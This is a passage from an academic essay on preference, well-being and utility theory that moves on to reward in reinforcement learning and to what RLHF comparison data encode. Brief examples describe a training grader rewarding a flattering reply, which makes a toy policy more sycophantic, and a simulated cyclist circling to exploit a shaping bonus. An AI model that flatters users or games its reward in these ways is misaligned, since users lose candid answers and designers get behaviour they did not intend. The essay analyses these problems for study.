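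In *Moral Realism* (1986), Peter Railton asks what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and wants a glass of milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. The two versions must be kept separate because full information changes what a person needs. For example, a tourist who knew everything would not need a guidebook, but she would want her ignorant self to buy one.

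These proposals handle the toothbrushing case well, and probably the cold water case. They don't resolve the case of the stranger, whose recovery you might still want if you knew all the facts, or that of the kidney donor, who already knew them. Their implications for deprivation are less clear. Nussbaum reports that the women in the village did begin to demand clean water, but people who have been resigned to deprivation all their lives could remain so even after learning a great deal.

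Sen and Williams object that the correction gives up what made the view attractive, the idea that it must be sensible to bring about what people want. A "true" preference may be one that nobody actually has. If people never come to want what they would want in ideal conditions, a policy that gives it to them may leave them dissatisfied. They also think the view reverses the relation between choice and value. We can sensibly choose something because it is valuable, but saying that it is valuable because we would choose it, even with full understanding, "would seem to remove the content from the notion of valuing". *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* argues that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences, if followed consistently, lead back to defining utility as happiness.

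Harsanyi also excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice from the preferences that society should count, even when they are someone's true preferences, because he thought that morality rests on general goodwill. This may be a good reason to ignore a sadist's wishes, but it has little to do with well-being, since satisfying those wishes might still benefit the sadist.

### Preferences as evidence

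Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, argue that well-being isn't preference satisfaction, since people can prefer things out of error or for other people's sake. Their target is cost-benefit analysis, which measures a policy's benefit by what people would pay for it. This assumes that willingness to pay indicates preferences and that satisfying preferences is what makes people better off. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, argues that well-being isn't the satisfaction of informed and rational preferences either.

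They nonetheless think that preferences can be good evidence of well-being. Someone who has often eaten both the soup and the salad at a café, and is ordering only for herself, probably knows which she will enjoy. If she orders the soup, that is a reason to think it is better for her, whether well-being is pleasure or something else. On this view, the hard cases are those in which preferences are poor evidence, because the kidney donor isn't trying to benefit herself and Broome was wrong about his teeth.

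This gives us a weaker bridging premise than the preference view, on which preference constitutes well-being and we can always move from "she prefers it" to "it is better for her". If preference is only evidence, we can conclude that it is probably better for her, provided that she knows the options well and is choosing for her own sake. Sarch (2015) argues that to support even this inference, Hausman and McPherson still have to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or are at least the best evidence we have. We usually test an indicator by comparing it with what it indicates, but here we would need some independent idea of how well people's lives are going.

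### Harsanyi's theorem

Utilitarians also want to add up the well-being of different people. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on each individual but gave no argument for summing. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, tried to supply one. His aggregation theorem concerns a fixed group of people and the lotteries over some list of outcomes. It has three premises:

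- Each person's ranking of the lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The overall ranking, from the point of view of the whole group, satisfies them too.
- If everyone ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M, then so does the overall ranking. If at least one person also ranks L strictly higher, then L is strictly higher overall. (This is a version of the Pareto principle.)

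It follows that there are positive weights aᵢ such that the overall ranking orders lotteries by

$$V(L) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,U_i(L)$$

where Uᵢ(L) is the expected decision utility of L for person i. The reasoning is roughly as follows. By the Pareto principle, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utility are equally good overall, so overall value depends only on the list of individual expected utilities. If we toss a fair coin between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of what the two lotteries would give her. Because the overall ranking obeys the same axioms, its value is also the average of the two. A function that always turns averages into averages in this way must be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

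All three premises are plausible, but critics have found problems with them. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying the axioms to the overall ranking. Suppose it would be equally good for Ann or Ben to get the only concert ticket. The independence axiom then implies that a coin toss is no better than giving the ticket to Ann, but the toss seems fairer.

Broome's *Ethics out of Economics* gives an example that challenges the Pareto principle. A river is about to flood one side of a valley. The flood will ruin the farmers on that side and enrich those on the other, who will have fewer competitors. The government could levy a tax to prevent the flood, which would leave everyone modestly prosperous. Each farmer thinks the river will probably flood the other side, so they all prefer to take the risk. None of them is irrational or ill informed. But the flood is certain to ruin half of them,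 and if ruin is bad enough, they unanimously prefer the worse option. Broome is inclined to say that the government should respect their wishes anyway, which is a view about who should decide rather than what is good. Harsanyi's theorem avoids the problem by assigning each lottery a single set of probabilities, but people affected by real policies often disagree about the odds.

### What the weighted sum adds up

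Sen denied that the theorem establishes utilitarianism, even if we accept its premises. Classical utilitarianism is about the sum of people's well-being, whereas the theorem is about a sum of decision utilities, and Sen complained that it contains "no independent concept of individual utilities" for social welfare to be the sum of. John Weymark added in 1991 that even the summing depends on which numbers we use to represent each person's preferences. Many other numbers represent the same preferences, and if we use those instead, the formula is generally no longer a simple weighted sum.

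Suppose Ann's and Ben's decision utilities are each the square root of their well-being, and we weight them equally. One policy would give Ann a well-being of 100 and Ben 0, and another would give each 36.

| | Ann's and Ben's well-being | Sum of well-being | Sum of decision utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Second policy | 36 and 36 | 72 | 12 |

A classical utilitarian chooses the first policy, but Harsanyi's formula selects the second. Broome points out that in a case like this the theorem supports prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The theorem supports utilitarianism only if Bernoulli's hypothesis is true.

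In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi defends the use of decision utilities with the example of a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so at those odds the man must attach at least about 1,000 times as much importance to winning as to losing his stake, perhaps because he badly needs a deposit for a car. That may be why he bets, but he may also just enjoy gambling. We can't tell from his choice alone how much of his decision utility comes from the importance of the prize and how much from his attitude to risk.

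Greaves has a better reply on Harsanyi's behalf. Sen's objection assumes that "well-being" already had a definite scale, which decision utility might fail to match. Greaves compares this to calling one cube-shaped package "twice as big" as another. Everyone agrees which is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Greaves argues that talk about amounts of well-being was probably indeterminate in the same way before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi could use gambles to fix the scale, and the theorem then supports a weighted form of utilitarianism.

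Broome supports the proposal by suggesting that one gain in well-being is larger than another if it counts for more when we weigh them against each other. Decision utilities measure how much gains count in gambles within a single life and, given Harsanyi's premises, between people. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, accepts that Broome's approach identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but doesn't think it adequately answers Sen's objection.

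Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, instead give well-being its own scale and try to prove that decision utility shares it. They begin with a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total well-being, and assume that this ranking can extend to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Under some technical conditions, decision utility is then a rescaling of well-being. But in Ann and Ben's case, no such extension exists, because every ranking that meets Harsanyi's conditions sometimes disagrees with the sum of well-being. Anyone who thinks risk to well-being is bad in itself can therefore reject the assumption.

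Greaves's reply is more promising, but it only partly connects preference to well-being. Her version of the theorem ranks lotteries for each person by how good they are for that person, whereas Harsanyi's ranks them by that person's preferences. Someone who starts with preferences, as economists usually do, must first show that people prefer what is better for them, and the kidney donor doesn't. Including the donor's decision utilities in the sum treats her concern for her colleague as part of her own good, so the colleague's recovery is counted twice.

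## Reward in reinforcement learning

Decision theorists start from an agent's preferences and construct a utility function to represent them. In reinforcement learning, designers usually choose the rewards first, and training then adjusts the agent so that it tends to collect more reward. In both cases, the agent's behaviour roughly fits a set of numbers, so it is easy to assume that a reward function is a utility function.

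### Reward, return and value

Researchers in this field model an agent's activity as a series of steps. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ and takes an action aₜ, and a reward rₜ follows, which is a single number. The policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

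The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a lower γ makes later rewards count for less. For a chatbot, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and an action is the next fragment of text. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many developers instead treat the whole reply as one action and normally set γ to 1.

The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy:

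$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s\,\right]$$

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for reaching its charger and nothing for anything else, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If it is three moves away and heads straight there, its return is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The value of its current state is 8.1, although its next move earns nothing. If its policy never took it to the charger, the value of the same state would be 0. "Value" here is a prediction of future reward under a particular policy, and it doesn't imply that the state is good for anyone.

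### One policy-gradient update

The algorithms that made RLHF popular use policy gradients, which means that they change the policy's settings directly to make well-rewarded actions more likely. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, updates the settings θ after each action like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last factor is the direction in which moving θ makes the chosen action more likely. The step size α is a small positive number, and the baseline b is often the average reward.

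Suppose a user asks whether she was right to cut off a friend, and a simple policy with one parameter, θ, chooses between two replies. It gives the flattering reply with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and the candid one otherwise, so at θ = 0 each has a probability of one half. The derivative of the flattering reply's log-probability with respect to θ is then 0.5. If the policy gives the flattering reply and a grader assigns it a reward of 1, a step size of 0.4 and a baseline of 0 make the new θ equal to 0 + 0.4 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2. This raises the probability of flattery to about 55%. A reward of −1 would have lowered it to about 45%.

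The reward affects the policy only by multiplying this change. It doesn't appear in the formula for the probability of a reply, and the policy had already produced its reply before the grader scored it. If we now delete the grader, the policy will go on flattering 55% of the time. A developer could feed rewards to a policy as part of its input, and a large network might learn to predict what its grader will reward, but the update requires neither. (Whether training nonetheless tends to produce systems that want reward is a separate question, which needs evidence about trained systems.)

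The baseline also makes a single reward risky to interpret. In one common variant, the policy generates several replies to the same prompt, and the baseline for each is the average score of the others. If three replies score 7, 9 and 9, the first has a baseline of 9 and an adjusted score of −2, so the update makes it less likely despite its positive reward. Adding 100 to all three scores would leave the adjusted scores, and therefore the update, unchanged.

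### Four uses of "reward"

Researchers use the word for at least four things:

- *A specification of a task.* *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, describes the user as defining a reward function to encourage some desired behaviour.
- *A training signal.* This is the number r in the update above.
- *A measure of how desirable a state is.* The reward for a state is then its immediate worth, such as what a solar panel costs.
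- *A biological learning signal.* This is whatever in an animal's brain does the work of r.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two roles for reward. Reward can define the task, and it can provide "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn the task efficiently. For example, a designer who wants a program to win at chess may add small rewards for capturing pieces without caring about captures for their own sake.

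The biological use contains a further ambiguity. In an example from de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a mouse hears a sound and then gets some cheese. A standard learning rule revises the value of the sound by the difference between what the mouse found and what it expected:

$$\delta = \left[\,r + V(s')\,\right] - V(s)$$

The first time the animal hears the sound and gets the cheese, the sound has a value of 0 and the cheese a reward of 1, so δ is 1 and the value of the sound rises to 1. The next time, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, although the reward is still 1. A 1997 study linked the activity of dopamine neurons to δ. If that is right, the dopamine signal and the reward the animal received are different quantities.

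Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the movement among such uses "slippage", and think it leads people to put preferences, goals, intentions and desires under one label. Alignment researchers then treat aligning AI with human values as learning a reward function, and use reward functions to formalise goals and intentions too. Yet computer scientists have long had other tools for this, such as logical specifications for goals and partial plans for intentions. This criticism of a habit in the literature doesn't show that any particular argument fails, but it helps us find arguments to check. *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have* (2022) points out a similar problem with "goal", which the field uses both for maximising return and for ordinary accomplishments such as getting to the refrigerator.

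De Font-Reaulx explains why it is tempting to equivocate about reward. If something in us plays the role of reward, it should be simple enough to serve as an innate learning signal, and it should also be what we are ultimately trying to achieve. The signals triggered by food, sex and injury meet the first requirement. But if we ultimately wanted only those signals, science and love would be mere means to them, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that triggered them. Acquired goals, such as the flourishing of one's children, fit the second requirement better. But we presumably acquire goals by learning, and that learning would need its own target.

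De Font-Reaulx assigns the two roles to different things. Reward signals are evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and pursues, much as retinal signals are evidence about an object's distance. Pressing the button would then only produce misleading evidence, like an optical illusion. This proposal is about people and animals, and it depends on the signals being reasonably accurate. If they track sugar when basic value depends on healthy eating, learning won't lead to the right estimates. For a machine, the policy-gradient update meets the first demand by construction, but it doesn't ensure that the machine meets the second.

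### What a state-by-state reward can express

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* concerns the first use, reward as a way to specify a task. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) describes it as the claim that we can understand any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. But in slides for their textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto ask whether such a number is an adequate notion of a goal and answer "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

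Whether the hypothesis is true depends partly on what the reward may depend on. The standard kind is a Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, usually the current state and action. Some simple tasks are beyond it. Suppose a robot visits a bedroom and then a study, and leaves either an apple or a pear in each. Its owner wants one of each fruit and doesn't mind which room gets which. If the state is just the room the robot is in, a Markov reward consists of four numbers: B(apple) and B(pear) for the bedroom, and S(apple) and S(pear) for the study. However we choose them,

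$$\underbrace{[B(\text{apple}) + S(\text{pear})] + [B(\text{pear}) + S(\text{apple})]}_{\text{the two outcomes she wants}} = \underbrace{[B(\text{apple}) + S(\text{apple})] + [B(\text{pear}) + S(\text{pear})]}_{\text{the two she doesn't}}$$

If both outcomes she wants had a higher return than both of the others, the left side would be larger than the right. But both sides contain the same four numbers, so no Markov reward expresses her preference. Discounting doesn't help, because it shrinks both study rewards by the same factor.

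This task has the same structure as one that Abel and colleagues used in their main proof. They considered specifying a task by a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and proved that each of these can specify tasks that no Markov reward can express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. They ran it on randomly chosen sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every setting they tried, it found no suitable reward for some of the sets, and this happened more often when the acceptable policies differed more from one another.

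*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives a simple test for whether a Markovian reward can make all the acceptable policies, and no others, optimal. Each state must have a fixed set of allowed actions, such that a policy is acceptable if and only if it always chooses from these sets. "Always go in the same direction" fails because the sets would have to include every direction in every state, which would also allow a policy that changes direction. Playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability fails too, because a set containing all three also allows a policy that always plays rock.

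A reward function can express the fruit task if the state includes which fruit the robot left in the bedroom. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for a pear in the study after an apple in the bedroom, or an apple after a pear, and 0 for everything else. The task was inexpressible only because the original description of the state left out something the owner cared about.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what a Markov reward requires. They begin with preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a utility function u over histories represents them. That is already enough for a reward that may depend on everything that has happened so far, since we can set the reward for each step to the amount by which it raises u. For a Markov reward, they proved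 that the preferences must also satisfy a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, and that the five together are sufficient. (The proof has a computer-checked version.) Given the other four, the new axiom amounts to requiring that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where t is a first step, h is whatever follows it, and γ(t) is a discount between 0 and 1 that may depend on t. It follows that putting the same first step in front of two futures can shrink the difference in utility between them, or remove it, but can't reverse it. The owner's preferences do reverse, because after an apple she wants a pear, and after a pear she wants an apple.

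The other four axioms also rule out some aims. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that completeness excludes anyone who thinks happiness and justice are sometimes incomparable. Bowling and colleagues show that maximising one quantity while keeping the expected value of another above a limit can violate independence and continuity. One response is to represent reward with several numbers instead of one. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that such a reward can characterise any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

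*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the reward hypothesis as "axiomatically settled" by Bowling and colleagues' theorem. The theorem settles what the hypothesis assumes, but not whether every goal meets those assumptions or whether we can always enlarge the state enough in practice. In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) note that agents built from deep neural networks construct their own states from what they observe, and that these states may never contain everything relevant.

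### Are reward and utility interchangeable?

Writers on AI safety sometimes say they will use "reward function" and "utility function" interchangeably, on the grounds that for any finite utility function one can design a reward function that represents it, and vice versa. This is a convention and not an equivocation because they state the assumption openly, and we can use the theorems to check how far it holds.

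Getting utility from reward is easy. If we rank lotteries over histories by their expected return, the return is a utility function for that ranking. Getting reward from utility requires either the fifth axiom or a state that records enough of the past. For example, in a task with a fixed end and no discounting, a designer can always give the whole utility of a history as a single reward at the last step, provided that the last state contains the history. The convention is therefore sound only for someone who lets the state include everything that matters, rather than taking the state as given.

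Even where the convention is sound, it only allows us to replace one function with another that ranks histories in the same way. We can't infer from "the designers trained this system with R" that "R is this system's utility function", because a decision utility has to represent the agent's own preferences. Suppose the grader gives flattery a reward of 1 and candour a reward of 0. After one update, our tiny policy still gives the candid reply 45% of the time, so its choices don't maximise R. The inference needs the further premise that training produces a policy whose choices fit the reward function, which for any real system is a factual claim about how the training went.

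### Shaping rewards in a corridor

Designers often add rewards purely to speed up learning, a practice called reward shaping. These additions may change the task. Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations* cite a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

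Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a safe way to do it. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for moving from s to s′:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent starts in square A of a corridor of three squares, A, B and C. It can move left or right, and moving left from A leaves it where it is. Every move has a reward of −1, and the task ends when the agent reaches C. There is no discounting. The best policy is to go right twice, for a return of −2.

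The table compares this reward function with three others. "Distance" uses the potentials −2, −1 and 0 for A, B and C, which reflect how far each square is from the end. "Lopsided" uses the arbitrary potentials 0, 5 and 0. "Bonus" adds 3 to the reward for every move to the right and isn't based on a potential.

| Move or route | Original | Distance | Lopsided | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
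| A to B | −1 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| B to A | −1 | −2 | −6 | −1 |
| B to C | −1 | 0 | −6 | 2 |
| Straight to C (A, B, C) | −2 | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| Detour (A, B, A) | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |

In each of the first three columns, a detour loses the agent two points, so going straight to C remains the best policy even though the rewards differ. In the last column, each detour gains the agent a point, so its best policy is to go back and forth forever, like the cyclist.

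Rewarding changes in a potential Φ doesn't change which policy is best, because the potentials of intermediate states cancel. An agent that passes through B gains Φ(B) on the way in and loses it on the way out, so a route from A to C changes the return by Φ(C) − Φ(A), whatever happens in between. With discounting, and a potential of 0 at the end, the change is −Φ(A), which is the same for every policy. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless we know more about the environment, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive number, may make the best policy worse under the original rewards.

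Shaping still affects how quickly an agent learns. In the distance column, the right move has the higher reward in each square, so the agent doesn't have to look ahead. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, adding shaping rewards leads to the same updates as starting with value estimates based on the potentials. Part of such a reward function is therefore a hint about how to do the task, unrelated to what the designer wants. Müller and Kudenko (2025) found that how well the hint works depends on the agent's initial estimates, and that shifting the potentials can make it work better without changing the preferences they encode.

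### What we can read off a reward function

If we know the rewards, the discount factor and how actions lead from state to state, we can work out the return of any policy and find the best one. We can't tell from the rewards alone how desirable a particular state is. Someone who read the lopsided column as a measure of desirability would conclude that the designer likes B and dislikes the end of the corridor, when she only wants the agent to reach the end quickly. We also can't tell from the rewards which policy a training run found, let alone whether the resulting system represents reward as something to pursue.

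Inferring reward from behaviour is even less certain. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculated how much an observer could learn with unlimited data. Someone who watches perfect behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions that make the same actions best, such as those in the first three columns of the table. Choices between lotteries over whole trajectories reveal more. They determine the reward function except for multiplication by a positive number, shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to transitions that the agent can never reach. The first two correspond to the a and b in the rescaling v = au + b that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem leaves undetermined.

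The remaining ambiguity is harmless while the environment stays the same, since the same behaviour is optimal under every candidate reward function, but it can matter a great deal if the environment changes. Suppose that pressing a button leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for either room, and another gives 2 for red and 0 for blue. The expected reward for pressing is 1 under both, so behaviour in this environment doesn't distinguish them. If someone rewires the button so that it always leads to the blue room, the expected reward for pressing it is still 1 under the first function but 0 under the second. Skalse and colleagues proved more generally that if an action has different effects in the new environment, a reward function that fitted the old one perfectly may assign that action any expected reward.

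## What RLHF comparison data record

A designer can easily write a reward function for a robot that has to reach its charger, but nobody knows how to write one for a good reply to a personal question. In RLHF, developers therefore estimate the reward function from people's choices between pairs of outputs. Researchers call these choices "preferences".

### How "preference" reached RLHF

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces RLHF back to several fields. The idea of measuring preferences came from decision theory. The paper starts that history in 1662 with the *Port-Royal Logic*, which advised readers to consider both how good or bad an outcome is and how probable it is, and continues through Bentham and Ramsey to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Much of the mathematics came from control theory, where engineers usually have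 a clear measure of success, such as using as little energy as possible.

The Bradley-Terry model, the formula that turns comparisons into scores, dates back to the 1920s. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed a statistical model of how people compare two stimuli. At about the same time, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo devised a way to estimate the "playing strengths" of competitors in a tournament from their wins and losses. These numbers predicted who would win and did not measure what anybody wanted. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) recounts that Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952.

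Early RLHF researchers used human comparisons to train agents on control problems. From 2019, others applied the method to language models, first for general text and summaries. In 2022, OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions of all kinds.

Lambert and colleagues distinguish the assumptions that earlier theories stated explicitly from "presumptions", which practitioners adopt as common practice. One presumption is that "pairwise preferences can suitably perform as a basis of human values". Lambert and colleagues prefer the term "reward model" because developers use the model as a target for optimisation, and it may not represent human values accurately. In the later book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert adds that RLHF papers don't always distinguish the technical sense of "value" in reinforcement learning from its moral sense.

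Lambert and colleagues also write that, in theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem lets designers represent preferences with a single function. They doubt that its assumptions hold in RLHF, partly because people's preferences drift and depend on how the options appear on screen. A simpler problem is that the theorem starts from preferences between lotteries, while annotators compare two definite pieces of text. The annotators' choices therefore can't show whether their preferences satisfy the independence or continuity axioms, and a score that fits those choices isn't a decision utility in the theorem's sense.

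### From prompt to click

Suppose a company pays an annotator to compare two replies to a user who asked whether she was right to cut off a friend. Reply A is candid and reply B is flattering. The annotator has already read the company's instructions, which determine what question she is answering when she picks a reply.

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes OpenAI's instruction to the InstructGPT annotators to evaluate outputs "to ensure that they are helpful, truthful, and harmless". An annotator following this instruction may pick the candid reply because it is more truthful, even if she would rather have received the flattering one. The InstructGPT researchers acknowledged that the standard was theirs, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". When selecting annotators, they marked down candidates who agreed with them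 less than 75% of the time.

Other projects have used more specific standards. Researchers at DeepMind asked annotators whether replies broke rules such as "Do not offer financial advice". The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) require annotators to rate each response on five axes, rank the responses by strength of preference, and justify the ranking in writing. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators learned to apply four defined dimensions of quality and then had to click either "Prefer Report 1" or "Prefer Report 2". The researchers didn't fix how much each dimension should count, because they wanted to learn from the data how people trade them off. The clicks therefore reflect both the researchers' dimensions and the annotators' own weighting of them.

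Some projects do ask people what they want. The instructions for Community Alignment told annotators to "rely solely on your own opinion and personal preferences". *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes that dataset, notes that annotators providing "preference" data often have to apply an external rubric instead. Anthropic took an intermediate approach in 2022, asking crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness but letting them interpret both words "as they see fit". According to *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), many protocols don't fully specify the criteria, so the reward model has to learn them implicitly from the judgments.

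Coyne distinguishes three roles that annotators can play. They can extend the designers' own judgments to new cases, provide evidence about some fact (such as whether a reply is harmful, or whether the community would find it offensive), or decide how the system should behave with the authority of a representative group. An annotator who has to judge whether a reply is "harmless" may not know whether to apply company policy, her own view or her community's. If annotators choose differently, the dataset will contain answers to different questions. Coyne suggests this may partly explain why annotators often disagree.

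Some interfaces also let the annotator say how strongly she favours a reply. Many use a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and an early one at Anthropic used eight points with no tie. Lambert reports that Anthropic and others reduced these answers to a binary signal before training. For each comparison, the training data then contain a prompt, a "chosen" reply and a "rejected" one. The chosen reply need not be good, because an annotator who sees two wrong answers can still pick the less wrong one.

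### From clicks to scores

Developers usually build a reward model by modifying a language model so that it outputs a single number, r(x, y), for a prompt x and a reply y. To fit these numbers to the comparison labels, they use the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability of picking A over B depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]}}$$

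Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each label, it reduces the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[r(x,\,\text{chosen}) - r(x,\,\text{rejected})]}}$$

Suppose 100 annotators compare the two replies, and 75 pick the candid one. The average loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also 75%, which means that

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \ln \frac{0.75}{0.25} = \ln 3 \approx 1.1$$

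If we had only one label for this pair and could set the two scores freely, the loss would keep falling as the gap between them grew, so the gap would have no best value. A real reward model avoids this because the same weights determine the scores of many other replies, and because developers usually stop after one pass through the data. Its score for a reply is therefore a prediction from patterns across many comparisons. Lambert and colleagues report that reward models in early RLHF projects agreed with people about 60 to 75% of the time.

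The gap of 1.1 is a cardinal quantity that comes from disagreement among the annotators, not from pleasure, as in Bentham's theory, or from gambles, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's. If all 100 annotators had picked the candid reply, no finite gap would fit best, even if each thought that reply only slightly better.

### Three populations with the same score

If annotators pick the candid reply over the flattering one 75% of the time, the inconsistency can have several causes. Every annotator might mildly favour the candid reply and have a 75% chance of picking it on any occasion. Three quarters of them might firmly favour it and a quarter firmly favour the flattering reply. Or half might firmly favour the candid reply, while the other half see no difference and click at random because the interface doesn't offer a tie. The reward model learns the same reward gap between the two replies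 in all three cases.

In the second population, the gap of 1.1 doesn't describe anybody, because each person would always make the same choice. Economists call this a problem of identification, the question of whether data can distinguish the true model from others that would produce the same observations (Rawat, 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*).

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, worked out exactly what different kinds of data can identify. They proved that anonymous forced choices reveal the overall pick rate but, unless it is 0 or 100%, neither how much of the disagreement is stable nor how many annotators have no strict preference. Asking the same annotator twice identifies the first, and letting annotators decline to choose identifies the second. We can see why by calculating what each population would do:

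| Population | Picks A | Two different people disagree | Same person changes answer | Declines to choose, if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leans towards A, with noise | 75% | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0% |
| 75% firmly for A, 25% firmly for B | 75% | 37.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 50% firmly for A, 50% indifferent | 75% | 37.5% | 25% | 50% |

Ordinary comparison data contain only the figures in the first two columns, which are the same for all three populations. The calculation assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on remembering the first, which would be hard to ensure in practice. Saravanan and colleagues tested their methods only on synthetic data, so their results show what developers would need to collect, but not which population real annotators resemble.

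### What else the score leaves open

Even with unlimited data and a model that fits perfectly, the labels determine only differences between scores. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a positive score doesn't mean that a reply is acceptable. Since each comparison is between replies to the same prompt, we could also add a different number for each prompt without changing the predictions. So we can't conclude that a reply with a score of 5 to a medical question is better than a reply with a score of 2 to a request for a poem.

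The size of a gap doesn't measure importance either. Suppose 95% of annotators reject a reply because it contains an obvious spelling mistake. The gap is ln 19, about 2.9. If another reply recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, but only 60% of annotators notice and reject it, the gap is ln 1.5, about 0.4. The dose matters far more, but the spelling mistake has a larger effect on the score because it is easier to see.

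*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice in statistics and calls these scores "utilities". Here, a utility is a parameter that predicts how often one item will beat another, not a measure of well-being or a number that represents preferences between gambles. Statisticians also use the term for a tennis player's estimated strength.

The estimated gaps also depend on how we model the noise. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) explains that Thurstone's standard model assumes a normal distribution for the difference between two stimuli, while Bradley and Terry's assumes a logistic one. With the logistic distribution, a 90% pick rate implies a gap exactly twice as large as a 75% pick rate does, but with the normal distribution it is about 1.9 times as large. In practice the two models usually give nearly identical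 estimates, but the discrepancy shows that we can't read the ratio between two gaps directly from the choices.

Some patterns of choices don't fit any set of scores. If most annotators pick A over B, B over C and C over A, then A would have to score higher than itself. Scores can also fail to fit when the majorities form a consistent ranking. If 75% pick A over B and 75% pick B over C, the two score gaps add up to 2 ln 3, so the model predicts that 90% will pick A over C. If the true figure is 80%, all three majorities agree with the ranking A, B, C, but no scores reproduce all three percentages. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) shows that fitting the model in such cases finds the closest approximation that scores allow, according to a standard measure of the distance between probability distributions. A network will output a score for each reply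 whether or not the annotators' judgments fit the model, so the existence of scores isn't evidence that the judgments fit.

### From scores to a policy, with or without a reward model

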